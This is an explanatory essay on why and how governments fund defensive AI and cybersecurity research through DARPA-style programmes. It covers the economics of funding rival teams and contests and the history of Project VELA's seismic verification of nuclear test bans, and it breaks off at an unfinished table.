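# Public funding of defensive AI research and DARPA-style competitive programmes

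## Why states fund defensive AI research, and how an ARPA-style programme works

Defensive AI technology means tools whose main use is to prevent, detect or limit harm from AI systems or from attackers who use them. This includes AI used for cyberdefence. Governments in several countries fund research on such tools, often through agencies modelled on DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The United States created DARPA (as ARPA) in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Such an agency does little research itself. One official, the programme manager, sets a technical goal, pays outside teams to pursue it, and drops or redirects those that fall short. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, works in much the same way but calls this official a programme director.

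Automatic patching is probably the most familiar defensive tool. A program searches software for vulnerabilities and writes patches without human help. With formally verified software, engineers specify exactly what a program must and must not do, and a machine checks a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification. A third kind of tool would monitor AI agreements. If states ever agree to limit the largest training runs, for example, each will want instruments that show whether the others are complying.

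The word "verification" has two unrelated senses in this field. Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by machine, that software or hardware behaves as its specification says. Compliance verification is checking that a state or company keeps an agreement. A proof covers every case that the specification covers, whereas an inspector weighs evidence from a party that may be hiding something. (The two do meet in places: an inspector would like a proof that nobody can trick the monitoring device's own software.)

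Public programmes define the field slightly differently. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*, the US Department of Energy's AI-FORTS programme covers threats to energy infrastructure from attackers who use AI, the use of AI in cyberdefence, and the protection of AI already in energy systems. The department reports 95 per cent accuracy in detecting and locating cyber threats for one of its projects, but this figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate.

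### Why private firms may underfund it

Suppose a flaw in a shared piece of software will cost each of 10,000 companies $100 on average, and a repair costs $50,000. The repair is worth $1 million to the companies together, but no single company will spend $50,000 to save $100. In general, if *n* users each gain *b* from a repair that costs *C*, the group benefits whenever *n* × *b* is greater than *C*, but a user acting alone will pay only if *b* is greater than *C*. Companies sometimes share the cost, but each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

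Much of the world's software fits this description. Fisher (2025), then director of a DARPA office, used XZ as an example in a keynote to security researchers. XZ is a data-compression format widely used on Linux systems, and one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work of maintaining it. Someone using the name Jia Tan gained partial control of the project and planted a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in 2024 while investigating something else.

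When an attacker can choose whether to strike, expected damage can depend on firms' combined resilience, so one firm's spending also helps protect the others. Auray and Loss (2026), in *Geopolitical Risk, Firm Resilience, and Regulation*, model this with firms that invest in resilience, a hostile attacker, and a regulator who can subsidise the firms but bears a cost in raising the money. A subsidy can lead firms to spend more, but the regulator may not know their costs, so a low-cost firm can pose as a high-cost one to collect a larger payment. The regulator's best policy is then to buy less resilience than it would with full information, which gives the attacker more reason to strike. This is a theoretical result about subsidies to firms, not research funding, but it is a reason to doubt that public money closes the whole investment gap.

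Buyers also struggle to tell secure software from insecure software. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of problem in 1970 using the example of used cars. If buyers cannot recognise a good car, they will not pay extra for one, and sellers of good cars leave the market. A software company that spends heavily on security has the same problem, because its customers cannot easily check its claims. Formal verification should help, since a customer's computer can check a proof. Russia disabled thousands of the satellite company Viasat's modems on the day it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Viasat now uses Argo, a tool from the security company Atalanta. Viasat's chief of cyber strategy said that the technology hardens the network and also produces the mathematics to back up that claim, according to the Associated Press report *AI-assisted tool helped secure satellite communication system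 after 2022 Russian hacking* (2026).

The market for such proofs has been slow to appear, though. Greg Shannon, chief cybersecurity scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told the Associated Press that DARPA had probably put "well over $2 billion" into formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include formal verification, over a couple of decades. He expects the tools to take another decade or two to become standard. In June 2025 DARPA (2025) brought together more than 300 people from government, industry and universities with the stated hope of starting a market for formal methods. Long public spending with little private demand is consistent with the underfunding argument, but it is just as consistent with the tools costing more than they were worth to most buyers. The spending total alone cannot show which explanation is right.

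The case for public funding looks strongest for tools to monitor an AI agreement. A company that built such a tool today would have few customers, because the main buyers would be governments that had already signed an agreement, and governments hesitate to sign agreements they cannot check. Someone therefore has to pay for the tools before the demand exists, and probably only a state or a philanthropist would. ARPA, for example, was already funding research on detecting nuclear tests, under Project VELA, before the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

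One argument against public funding is that AI laboratories and security firms now spend heavily on defence. They have commercial reasons to, since customers want protection and a model that helps attackers is bad for a laboratory's business. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Defense One (2026) that all the big technology companies were using AI models to find vulnerabilities and were trying to automate the patching. He expected the practice to spread across industry and government. If he is right, a government that funds general-purpose patching tools in 2026 may be paying for something that companies would have developed anyway.

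This objection is strong for automatic patching and for customers with money. It is weaker for the rural hospitals and wastewater plants mentioned in the same Defense One article, which use plenty of software but employ few people to fix it, and it hardly applies to treaty monitoring. A large total of private spending also does not by itself refute the underfunding argument, which concerns whether the next dollar of defence would be worth more to everyone than to the firm that spends it. Private spending does, however, affect where a public funder should look. In a June 2026 call for research proposals, one DARPA office barred work that applicants had already completed or that a government agency had already agreed to fund. No such rule covers work that a company was about to do with its own money, so the programme manager has to judge whether to fund it.

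### Steering the order in which technologies arrive

A separate argument for public funding is that some technologies reduce the risks others create, so a government can lower total risk by changing which comes first. Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors set out this argument in 2022 under the name differential technology development, building on an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed two decades earlier. A government can delay the risky technology, or speed up three kinds of protective technology: safety technologies that make the risky one less dangerous, defensive technologies that protect society from it, and substitutes that give similar benefits with less risk.

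The argument also applies to defences that someone would eventually build without public funding. If a method of automated attack will be widely available in five years and the matching defence in eight, society is exposed for three years. Funding that brings the defence forward to year six cuts the exposure to one year. This matters for the objection about private spending, because a company working to its own timetable may deliver too late.

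Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a related case in a 2023 essay for what he called "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defensive, though he also meant it to suggest decentralised and democratic. He wants people to build quickly and to favour technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as cyberdefence, protection against pandemics and sturdier infrastructure. He puts more weight on building than Sandbrink and his co-authors, who address governments and allow for deliberate delay. He also distrusts concentrated power, including the power of whoever would enforce a delay, so a defence ministry that funds defensive AI does not quite fit d/acc, even where he would like the tools.

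Both arguments assume that a funder can tell in advance which technologies will turn out defensive, which there is good reason to doubt. Intrinsic Market Resilience (IMR), a new DARPA programme, looks for exploitable flaws in the rules of electronic markets. Its manager, Matthew Wilding, acknowledged to Business Insider that attackers could use the same technologies, as the Romanian outlet Capital reported in *Pentagonul dezvoltă un sistem AI pentru protejarea piețelor financiare*. In February 2026 the Pentagon was in talks with AI companies about systems to find vulnerabilities in China's power grids, according to a Financial Times story that UNN relayed in *Pentagon initiates creation of AI tools for automated cyberattacks*. Software that finds flaws in a power grid can do so whoever owns the grid. DARPA's purpose is also not purely defensive. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, described it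 in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* as preventing or creating strategic surprise.

The objection applies much more strongly to finding flaws than to fixing them. A list of weaknesses is useful to both attackers and defenders, but a repair is useful mainly to whoever can install it, and an attacker learns little from a proof that a weakness is gone, except to try elsewhere. A funder therefore does not need to foresee every use of a technology. It can put more of its money into repair and proof, and let defenders use the flaw-finding tools first. This makes the prediction easier but still necessary, because defenders keep their head start only until others get the tools.

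### From the manager's pitch to the end of a programme

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, identify the defining features of an ARPA-style agency as administrative flexibility and programme managers with the authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively. They think the model suits mission-driven research on technologies at the bottom of an "S-curve", where progress is still slow but may soon become steep, and in fields where the ordinary system of innovation works badly. Practice varies a good deal, and Ranka, in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation*, warns that every programme manager will give a different view of the agency.

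A DARPA manager typically serves three to five years and has to pitch a programme to senior leadership before asking anyone for proposals (Federal Times, 2017). In the pitch, the manager answers eight questions from George Heilmeier, a former director, which the agency publishes as the *Heilmeier Catechism* and Missouri S&T reprints in *Learn More about Collaborating with DARPA*. The manager must explain in plain words what the programme is trying to do, how it is done today and the limits of current practice, what is new in the approach and why it should succeed, who cares, what the risks are, how much it will cost, and how long it will take. The last question is what mid-term and final "exams" will check for success, so the manager has to name the tests before any team has results to defend.

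A manager can gather evidence for the pitch with a "seedling", a small award to test whether an idea is worth a programme. DARPA (2025) strongly emphasises seedlings because they often inform new programmes. One of its offices offers to make these awards within 30 days of notifying the winner if the applicant accepts a fixed set of terms. Another office has a scheme for starting small, focused investments less than 120 days after somebody has the idea.

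IMR came out of a seedling. Working from public regulatory filings, researchers hand-coded about 10 per cent of the Nasdaq exchange's order-processing rules as a model in the programming language OCaml. They conjectured that the order book, the exchange's running list of offers to buy and sell, contains only orders that can execute. An automated reasoning program disproved this by finding counterexamples. A large language model added assumptions to steer the search past trivial flaws. The team found that banning one unusual use of pegged orders (orders whose price follows a reference price) solved the problem, and proved the conjecture for the repaired model. The Vanguard USA gave this account from DARPA's slides.

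The full programme would automate those steps. DARPA's *Intrinsic Market Resilience* describes tools that model a market's design, identify hidden weaknesses and recommend repairs, for markets in shares, bonds, energy and cloud computing. Language models would turn technical specifications and filings into a form that a reasoning program can analyse. OrangeSlices AI's *DARPA Signals Upcoming AI Research Program Focused on Market Resilience* notes that the programme is concerned with adversaries who seek disruption rather than profit, a threat that DARPA thinks existing regulation and compliance work do not address. DARPA's slides cite the California energy crisis of 2000–2001, in which traders created artificial shortages at an estimated cost of $40 billion to $45 billion, and the 2010 "flash crash" in US share prices. An exchange bears only part of such losses, so the underfunding argument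 applies to it fairly directly.

In August 2026 DARPA (2026) still called IMR a possible future programme. It issued the solicitation on 24 September and met interested teams on 1 October. Abstracts are due on 22 October, and full proposals from invited teams are due on 7 December. The Vanguard USA took these dates, and the programme's structure and targets, from DARPA's slides and published answers to questions. DARPA's programme page predates the solicitation and gives only the aims.

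The work falls into three technical areas:

- Teams in the first build models of markets and test conjectures about their resilience.
- Teams in the second refine the conjectures and design repairs that remove a weakness without breaking normal trading.
- The third is independent evaluation, and no team in the first two may take part in it.

The ban on competing prevents teams from evaluating their own work. DARPA makes a similar separation in its DICE programme, where it assigns the common simulation environment to a dedicated third group rather than the research teams (DARPA, 2026). How many competing teams are worth funding in each area is a separate economic question.

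Before work starts, the agency and each team need an agreement under which money can move. Public funders have five main instruments, whose legal terms and effects differ considerably:

- A grant gives money for a stated research purpose and leaves the researchers largely free in how they pursue it.
- A procurement contract buys specified work or goods for the government's own use.
- An other transaction agreement is a US funding agreement exempt from most of the rules that govern federal procurement contracts and grants.
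- An inducement prize is money promised in advance to whoever meets a stated goal or ranks highest in a contest.
- A purchase commitment is a government's promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets stated requirements.

IMR is to run for 32 months in three phases, across the US fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Its main measure is the share of conjectures that end in either a proof or a counterexample. Both count as success because either gives the owner of a market useful information. An attempt fails if the reasoning program runs out of time without an answer. The target is 70 per cent in the first phase, 80 in the second and 95 in the third. A manager can use targets like these at a phase gate, a planned decision point for continuing, cutting or redirecting teams according to stated measures.

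A team could reach 70 per cent by asking easy questions. DARPA's plan partly guards against this by having teams start with a market they choose, move on to markets DARPA chooses, and finish with markets that prospective users have helped to select. Even then, settling a conjecture only establishes something about a model of the market. If the language model has misread a filing, the proof may be sound but not apply to the real market. The seedling reduced this risk by modelling a tenth of one exchange's order processing by hand, but the programme has to do without that manual work. The usefulness of the results will therefore depend heavily on whether the independent evaluators check the models against real markets as well as counting the proofs.

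A programme ends on schedule, and its manager often leaves soon after. Its results still have to pass into regular use, a step called transition, and DARPA has several schemes to help. It can place an entrepreneur with a research team for a year or more, and it runs commercial accelerators (DARPA, 2024). *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* outlines projects of about 24 months each in which DARPA and the armed services share the cost of trials of formal methods on working military systems. IMR's eventual users are mostly outside the military. DARPA can show an exchange that its rules contain a flaw and provide a repair with a proof attached, but it cannot make the exchange adopt the repair. A US stock exchange that wants to change its rules also generally has to file the change with the Securities and Exchange Commission first.

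## When it pays to fund several rival teams

An ARPA-style programme usually pays several teams to work on the same problem, even though the agency expects to use only one or two of the results. The economist Richard Nelson defended this practice in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), written while he was at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He favoured parallel projects when the technical advance is large, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when a prototype costs little compared with the finished system.

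Nelson took the argument further in a 1961 article, using an example that Scherer works through in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40 per cent chance that the tests will reveal a good design, which then takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing the design takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two built side by side, these fall to $88 million and 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40 to 64 per cent, which saves $12 million on average. A third costs slightly more than it saves but delivers the aircraft about four months sooner. Nelson assumed that each month of delay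 cost the Air Force $1 million, which makes three the best number.

Scherer objects that Nelson compared only prototypes built at the same time. The Air Force could instead build one, test it, and start another only if the first disappoints. With up to three prototypes in a row, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Building three at once is expected to cost about $10 million more and finish about 19 months sooner. Whether the extra money is worth spending depends on how much harm the delay would do, which may be a lot if attackers already have the tool that the research is meant to counter.

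### A rule for the number of teams

A simpler model ignores time and asks only whether anybody succeeds. Suppose that each of *k* teams succeeds with probability *p*, and that one team's success or failure has no bearing on another's. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose also that a single success is worth *V* and a second adds nothing. The *k*-th team then matters only if it succeeds and the other *k* − 1 all fail. If a team costs *c*, the *k*-th is worth funding as long as

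V × p × (1 − p)^(k − 1) ≥ c

Take a tool that would be worth £100 million to the public, teams that cost £5 million each, and a 20 per cent chance of success for each team. The first team adds £20 million of expected value and the second adds £16 million, because there is a 20 per cent chance that the first has already solved the problem. The seventh adds £5.2 million, just over its cost, and the eighth only £4.2 million. The funder should therefore pay for seven teams, which gives a 79 per cent chance of success and an expected gain of £44 million after costs. (DARPA also had seven finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge, but the seven here comes only from the figures I have chosen for *V*, *c* and *p*.)

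The number of teams worth funding does not depend very much on *V*, which helps because nobody knows the value of a defensive tool precisely. Doubling *V* to £200 million raises the number from seven to ten. Harder problems, where *p* is lower, justify more teams up to a point, after which even the first team is barely worth its cost. With *V* at the original £100 million, the rule justifies two teams if each has an 80 per cent chance of success, four at 50 per cent and seven at 20 per cent, but only three at 6 per cent.

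### When the teams can all fail together

The rule assumes that the teams fail independently, and this assumption matters far more than the exact value of the tool. Suppose all the teams use the same approach, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it can solve the problem. If it can, each team succeeds with probability 0.4. Each team's overall chance is still 20 per cent, but the value of each additional team falls much faster than it would if the teams failed independently.

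| Team | Added value if teams fail independently (£m) | Added value if all rely on one doubtful approach (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2nd | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| 3rd | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| 4th | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| 7th | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| 8th | 4.2 | 0.6 |

Only three teams are now worth funding at £5 million each, and together they have a 39 per cent chance of success. Paying for seven would raise that to just 49 per cent, because no number of teams can raise it above 50. Three teams using unrelated approaches, each with the same 20 per cent chance of success, would also reach 49 per cent, for £15 million instead of £35 million. Adding a different approach is therefore worth more than adding another team on the same one. Seven teams that all search for software flaws with the same language model may miss the same ones, so a manager might do better to replace a few of them with teams that use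 formal verification, even if those teams look slightly weaker.

Projects are likely to overlap somewhat even without a common approach. Scherer simulated research projects as darts thrown at random at a board with 100 possible inventions. When he threw 100 darts, about 36 on average hit an invention already hit by another. He notes that the duplication would be worse if one organisation launched all the projects and favoured certain approaches. This concern applies to a public agency, since it is a single organisation whose programme manager usually has a favourite approach.

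### Small first awards

The seven-team plan commits £35 million before the funder has any evidence of which teams are likely to succeed. Suppose instead that each team first gets £1 million for a short trial, and that the funder pays the remaining £4 million only to teams that pass. Assume that every team that would eventually succeed passes the trial, as do three in eight of those that would fail. Half of all teams then pass, and each team that passes has a 40 per cent chance of success.

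The expected cost of a team falls from £5 million to £3 million, while its initial chance of success remains 20 per cent. The funder should therefore start nine teams rather than seven. The chance that at least one succeeds rises to 87 per cent, the total expected cost falls to £27 million, and the expected gain after costs rises from £44 million to almost £60 million. The funder could do slightly better still by keeping at most five survivors, because a sixth would cost £4 million and add only £3.1 million of expected value.

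Real trials make mistakes. If this one wrongly rejected a quarter of the teams that would have succeeded, starting nine teams would still bring an expected gain of about £52 million. The advantage over the seven-team plan disappears only when the trial rejects about four in ten such teams. Staged elimination can therefore work with quite a crude test, provided the test is cheap and comes early.

The US atomic bomb project shows how hard it is to judge approaches early. According to Scherer, the government initially backed five ways of producing fissionable material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and their ranking by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and the government cancelled its production plant in November 1942. It later became the preferred method of poorer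 countries. The cancellation was probably right for a wartime project, but an approach that misses one deadline may still be the best in the long run.

*Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, a 1969 article by William Abernathy and Richard Rosenbloom, lists three benefits of continuing more than one approach: better information for the eventual choice, the ability to keep options open, and a hedge against a bad result. Eliminating teams gives up some of the hedge to save money. On the number of rounds, Scherer calculated the best plan for projects that each had a 1 per cent chance of success, where the funder launches a new batch only if the last one fails. Two batches were much more profitable than one, but a third and fourth added little.

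### What rivalry does to effort

So far we have assumed that each team's chance of success is fixed, however much competition it faces. Economists who study contests usually assume instead that competition affects how hard people work. In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) argues that research is difficult to contract for because the sponsor cannot observe how hard researchers work and a court cannot verify what they have found. A prize avoids both problems because the sponsor only has to promise to pay somebody. But each extra contestant lowers the others' chance of winning, so they work less, and Taylor concludes that a sponsor should limit entry.

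*Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1996) gives a model in which this effect is easy to calculate. Each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total research effort. If *m* identical contestants compete for a prize *P*, each spends P × (m − 1)/m² on research. For a £10 million prize, two contestants would spend £2.5 million each, while ten would spend £0.9 million each.

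Ten contestants still spend more in total than two, £9 million against £5 million. Fullerton and McAfee nevertheless recommend two, because the sponsor in their model can set the prize to obtain whatever total effort it wants and can charge contestants for entry. With identical contestants, the sponsor's net bill is then the cost of the research plus one fixed cost for each contestant. Extra contestants only add fixed costs, and a contest needs at least two. The result also holds for contestants with different costs, provided that the most expensive entrant's cost does not fall relative to the average as more enter. Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale also arrived at two in a 2003 model.

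This differs from Nelson's conclusion because the two models make different assumptions about what more effort produces. In Fullerton and McAfee's model, a team that works twice as hard gets twice as many independent tries at a good idea, so two teams working hard can search as widely as ten that do little. In Nelson's example, each team has one design, and no amount of work on it produces a second. A funder should therefore want more teams the more closely a problem resembles Nelson's.

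Most ARPA-style programmes also differ from a pure contest in paying teams as the work proceeds. A team with a one-in-seven chance of reaching the final still has its salaries covered, and a programme manager who visits regularly can see some of the effort that Taylor's sponsor cannot. Phase gates bring back part of the contest, though. Rosen (1985), in *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments*, found that removing weak contenders early saves the cost of testing them further, but that the top prizes must be especially large to keep the survivors working. Teams in early rounds compete partly for the chance to win later ones, and in the last round the gap between first and second prize has to replace that motive.

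### Evidence from software contests

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested these ideas with data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and automated tests scored their programs. TopCoder divided the entrants, often several hundred, into "rooms" of up to 20 direct rivals, and every room in a division got the same problems. Room sizes varied mostly by accident, because the number of entrants was not always a multiple of 20 and some registrants did not turn up. The researchers could therefore compare rooms of different sizes on the same problem, adjusting for contestants' past ratings. Their data cover 645 problems and 9,661 contests, where a contest is one room's attempt at one problem.

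The study measured a problem's uncertainty by the number of knowledge domains it involved, such as geometry or graph theory. Problems from a single domain usually have a standard solution. One of these, about stacking playing cards to form a bridge, drew 264 submissions, 82 per cent of them correct. A basketball problem that combined three domains was much harder, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

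| Change in score for each added rival | Average score in the room | Winning score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Single-domain problems | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Multi-domain problems | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Average scores were about 283 points, so these effects are modest, but they fit both theories. Extra rivals lowered the average, as contest theory predicts. They did much less harm to the winning score, because each one was also another chance of an exceptional solution. On multi-domain problems, this second effect offset the first. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but judging by the published standard errors, the gain of 2.2 points may not be distinguishable from zero. It is safer to conclude that extra rivals lowered the winning score on routine problems but not on uncertain ones.

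The study's results cannot show whether a programme manager should fund three teams or seven, because 99 per cent of the rooms had between 15 and 20 contestants. The contests also lasted only 75 minutes, so effort meant concentrating rather than hiring staff or buying equipment. A later study of 755 TopCoder contests by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) found that most contestants did worse against more rivals, but the most skilled did better. If that carries over to research programmes, adding another team is less likely to harm performance when the manager has already selected strong teams.

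### Secrecy, scarce experts and bad scores

Rival teams have a reason to hide what they learn, because a team that discovers in its third month that a method does not work gains if the others spend the rest of the year on it. In the seven-team example, suppose that sharing such findings would raise each team's chance of success from 20 to 25 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds would then rise from 79 to 87 per cent, so secrecy would cost the funder about £7.6 million in expected value, more than the price of a team. A manager can require sharing in the agreements, but a team that expects to face elimination will probably share as late as it can.

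There may also be too few experts to staff every team. If seven teams share enough qualified people for three, each team's chance of success might fall from 20 to 10 per cent. The seven teams would then have a 52 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 49 per cent for three fully staffed teams, and would cost £20 million more. This is a serious concern in fields like the compliance verification of AI agreements, where few people know both the hardware and the politics. Funding training, or recruiting people from neighbouring fields, may then do more good than another award.

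Competition can also make people hurry. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model scientists racing to publish first, who must weigh the benefit of improving their work against the risk that a rival will finish before them. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that these projects will be the most rushed and the lowest in quality. Hill and Stein tested this prediction in structural biology. A programme with fixed dates for its gates avoids part of this problem, because teams gain nothing by finishing early.

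Finally, the team with the highest score in a contest may not have built the best tool, partly because luck affects scores. Suppose seven teams are equally good and the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest score will be nearly 7 points above the teams' true level, and with 20 teams it will be more than 9 points above. An independent evaluator can correct for this by testing the leading teams again on new material.

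A new test does not help if the score measures the wrong thing. If a contest rewards patches that stop a known attack, a team could win by disabling the feature that the attack uses, even though its patch would be useless to anyone who needs that feature. If each of seven teams has a 10 per cent chance of finding such a shortcut, there is a 52 per cent chance that at least one will. Adding teams raises this chance in the same way that it raises the chance of a real solution. TopCoder gave contestants a reason to look for one another's mistakes. After the programming phase, they could examine a rival's code and submit a test designed to break it. A successful challenge earned 50 points and wiped out the rival's score for that problem, while a challenger who failed lost 25 points.

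## Project VELA: research to verify a nuclear test ban, from 1959

Project VELA was a US research programme on detecting nuclear explosions in other countries. ARPA took it on in September 1959 and stayed involved until 1996. *Detection and Identification of Nuclear Explosions Underground (Project VELA UNIFORM)* (Bates, 1962), written from ARPA's own test-detection office, described the project as the first full national effort to develop a technology for arms control. ARPA paid for instruments and records that many researchers could use, rather than running a contest. The Air Force already had a unit that needed the results.

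### The problem at Geneva

In July 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. They saw few difficulties in detecting explosions in the air or the sea. But an explosion deep underground may produce no detectable signal except seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The scientists had data from just one such test, Rainier, which the United States had conducted in Nevada the year before. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT. About ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves similar in size to Rainier's.

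The experts accepted only one method of telling explosions from earthquakes, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, or comprehensive test ban treaty (Richards and Zavales, 1996). An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. The conference recommended a network of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismographs. William Penney, the British delegate who proposed the network, expected it to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Two American physicists calculated that identifying events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations.

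The United States carried out more underground tests that October. The new data showed that first motion was harder to read through the background noise than the experts had assumed, and American officials now thought the network's threshold would be nearer 20 kilotons than 5. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity, a technique called decoupling, might make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker.

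President Eisenhower's science adviser appointed a panel under Lloyd Berkner to look for improvements. Its recommendations in March 1959 included putting modern instruments in 100 to 200 of the world's existing stations. The panel outlined spending of about $18 million a year on seismology, plus $12 million a year for two years of test explosions. US national support for pure seismology had been about $0.7 million a year, according to Richards and Zavales. The government did spend about $18 million a year on seismology.

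More data did not bring the two sides' experts together, at least at first. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, went through the records of a second technical meeting in late 1959. The Americans thought that an explosion's seismic magnitude *M* depended on its yield *Y*, in kilotons, as

M = 3.65 + log Y

The Soviet scientists left out some of the data, recalculated other points, and got

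M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

A one-kiloton explosion therefore had a magnitude of 3.65 for the Americans and 4.2 for the Soviets. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, the Americans counted 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as large as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets counted 3,000. Every scientist's position matched his nationality, although Barth found no instructions telling the American scientists to disagree and no evidence that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments.

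### What ARPA bought

The Defense Department began the programme on 2 September 1959, and a few weeks later ARPA Order 102 funded the Air Force to research monitoring. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) lists three goals: to detect smaller explosions, to identify them reliably, and to develop methods of on-site inspection, which meant locating events more precisely. According to Defense Media Network, the project had three parts: Vela Hotel (space), Vela Sierra (ground) and Vela Uniform (seismic).

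Under Vela Hotel, the United States launched satellites in pairs from October 1963. According to Sandia National Laboratories, they carried sensors to detect explosions in space, and later ones could also record flashes in the atmosphere. In 1979 one of them detected a signal whose cause is still disputed. A presidential panel offered a non-nuclear explanation, but several of the reports collected in Richelson's *The Vela Incident* concluded that a nuclear test was more likely.

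The best-known seismic purchase was the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN). The committee that guided its design wanted proven instruments that needed little further development. Each station had three seismometers for fast vibrations and three for slow ones. In each set, one measured vertical movement and two measured horizontal movement. A calibration pulse at the start and end of every record showed how the instrument was responding, so seismologists could compare records from any two stations. Few earlier networks had made this possible, according to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*. The network began with 123 stations. A centre in Washington copied the paper records onto microfilm and distributed them.

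ARPA also paid for arrays, groups of seismometers whose signals researchers add together. A wave from a distant explosion reaches each instrument at a slightly different time, so researchers shift the records to line up the wave before adding them. This strengthens the wave, while much of the random noise cancels. The Berkner panel had suggested going from 10 seismometers to 100 at each post, which would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √10, or about three, if the noise at each instrument were independent. Seismometers in deep boreholes improved the ratio five- to tenfold. The programme started with small arrays in the United States and went on to much larger ones, including the Large Aperture Seismic Array in Montana and NORSAR in Norway.

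ARPA carried out its chemical test explosions, but the nuclear ones stalled in 1960 because the American and Soviet governments could not agree on safeguards against using them to develop weapons. The Soviet worry was reasonable, since the Pentagon did plan to add weapons-effects experiments. Some nuclear tests took place after the 1963 treaty, including one under the Aleutian Islands in 1965. Another project, Dribble, was meant to test decoupling. In 1962 its managers expected a cavity for a 100-ton shot to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it. Richards and Zavales take this as a sign of how hard decoupling is, even for a country that does not need to hide the digging.

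Universities received about $6 million a year from ARPA for seismic research until 1983.

### From a seismic record to an identified explosion

The first step is detection. An analyst looks for the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave, which travels through the Earth's deep interior much as sound travels through air. It is strong out to about 1,000 kilometres from the source, weak or absent between 1,000 and 2,000, and strong again beyond that. The United States could therefore hope to detect Soviet tests from stations outside the Soviet Union.

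The analyst then has to work out which detections at different stations came from the same event. This is easy for a large earthquake, but much harder for something the size of Rainier.

Next comes location. An event has four unknowns: its latitude, longitude, depth and starting time. If *t₀* is the starting time and *Tᵢ* is the time a P-wave takes to travel from the event to station *i*, the wave should arrive at

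tᵢ = t₀ + Tᵢ

Four stations give four such equations, enough in principle to solve for the four unknowns. With more stations, the analyst chooses the place, depth and time that best fit all the arrivals. But the travel times depend on the rock along the way, and errors in them can make the results very wrong. When the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device 350 metres down in a New Mexico salt dome in 1961, seismologists estimated the depth at about 130 kilometres. Nobody can bury a bomb that deep, so they would have classed the explosion as an earthquake.

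If the estimates of depth and position are good, seismologists can use them alone to identify about 90 per cent of events of magnitude 4.5 and above as earthquakes, because these events are more than 30 kilometres deep or more than 25 kilometres out to sea. For the rest, they compare two magnitudes. The body-wave magnitude, *mb*, measures waves that have passed through the deep Earth, while the surface-wave magnitude, *Ms*, measures slower waves that spread over its surface. Explosions produce relatively weak surface waves. In data from Nevada, the *Ms* of an explosion was about 0.8 units lower than that of an earthquake with the same *mb*. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so the earthquake's surface waves were about 10^0.8, or six, times larger.

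First motion turned out to be very unreliable, because P-waves often grow gradually out of the noise and it can be impossible to tell whether the first movement was up or down. The Geneva experts had built their plan on a method that failed, and the solution came from surface waves, which they had hardly considered. This shows why Nelson wanted several approaches when nobody knows which is best.

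Estimating the yield is a separate step, and it depends heavily on local rock. Later work put the relation between seismic magnitude (M) and yield in kilotons (Y) at M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for a common kind of rock at the Nevada test site, and at M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for part of the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. An explosion of magnitude 4.75 would therefore be about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan.

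### How small an explosion it could identify

The thresholds below come mainly from Richards and Zavales. The 1971 detection figures are theoretical estimates by Whitham (1971) for stations whose operators shared data voluntarily. Waves are one-tenth as large for each one-unit drop in magnitude.

| Period | What seismologists could do |
|---|---|
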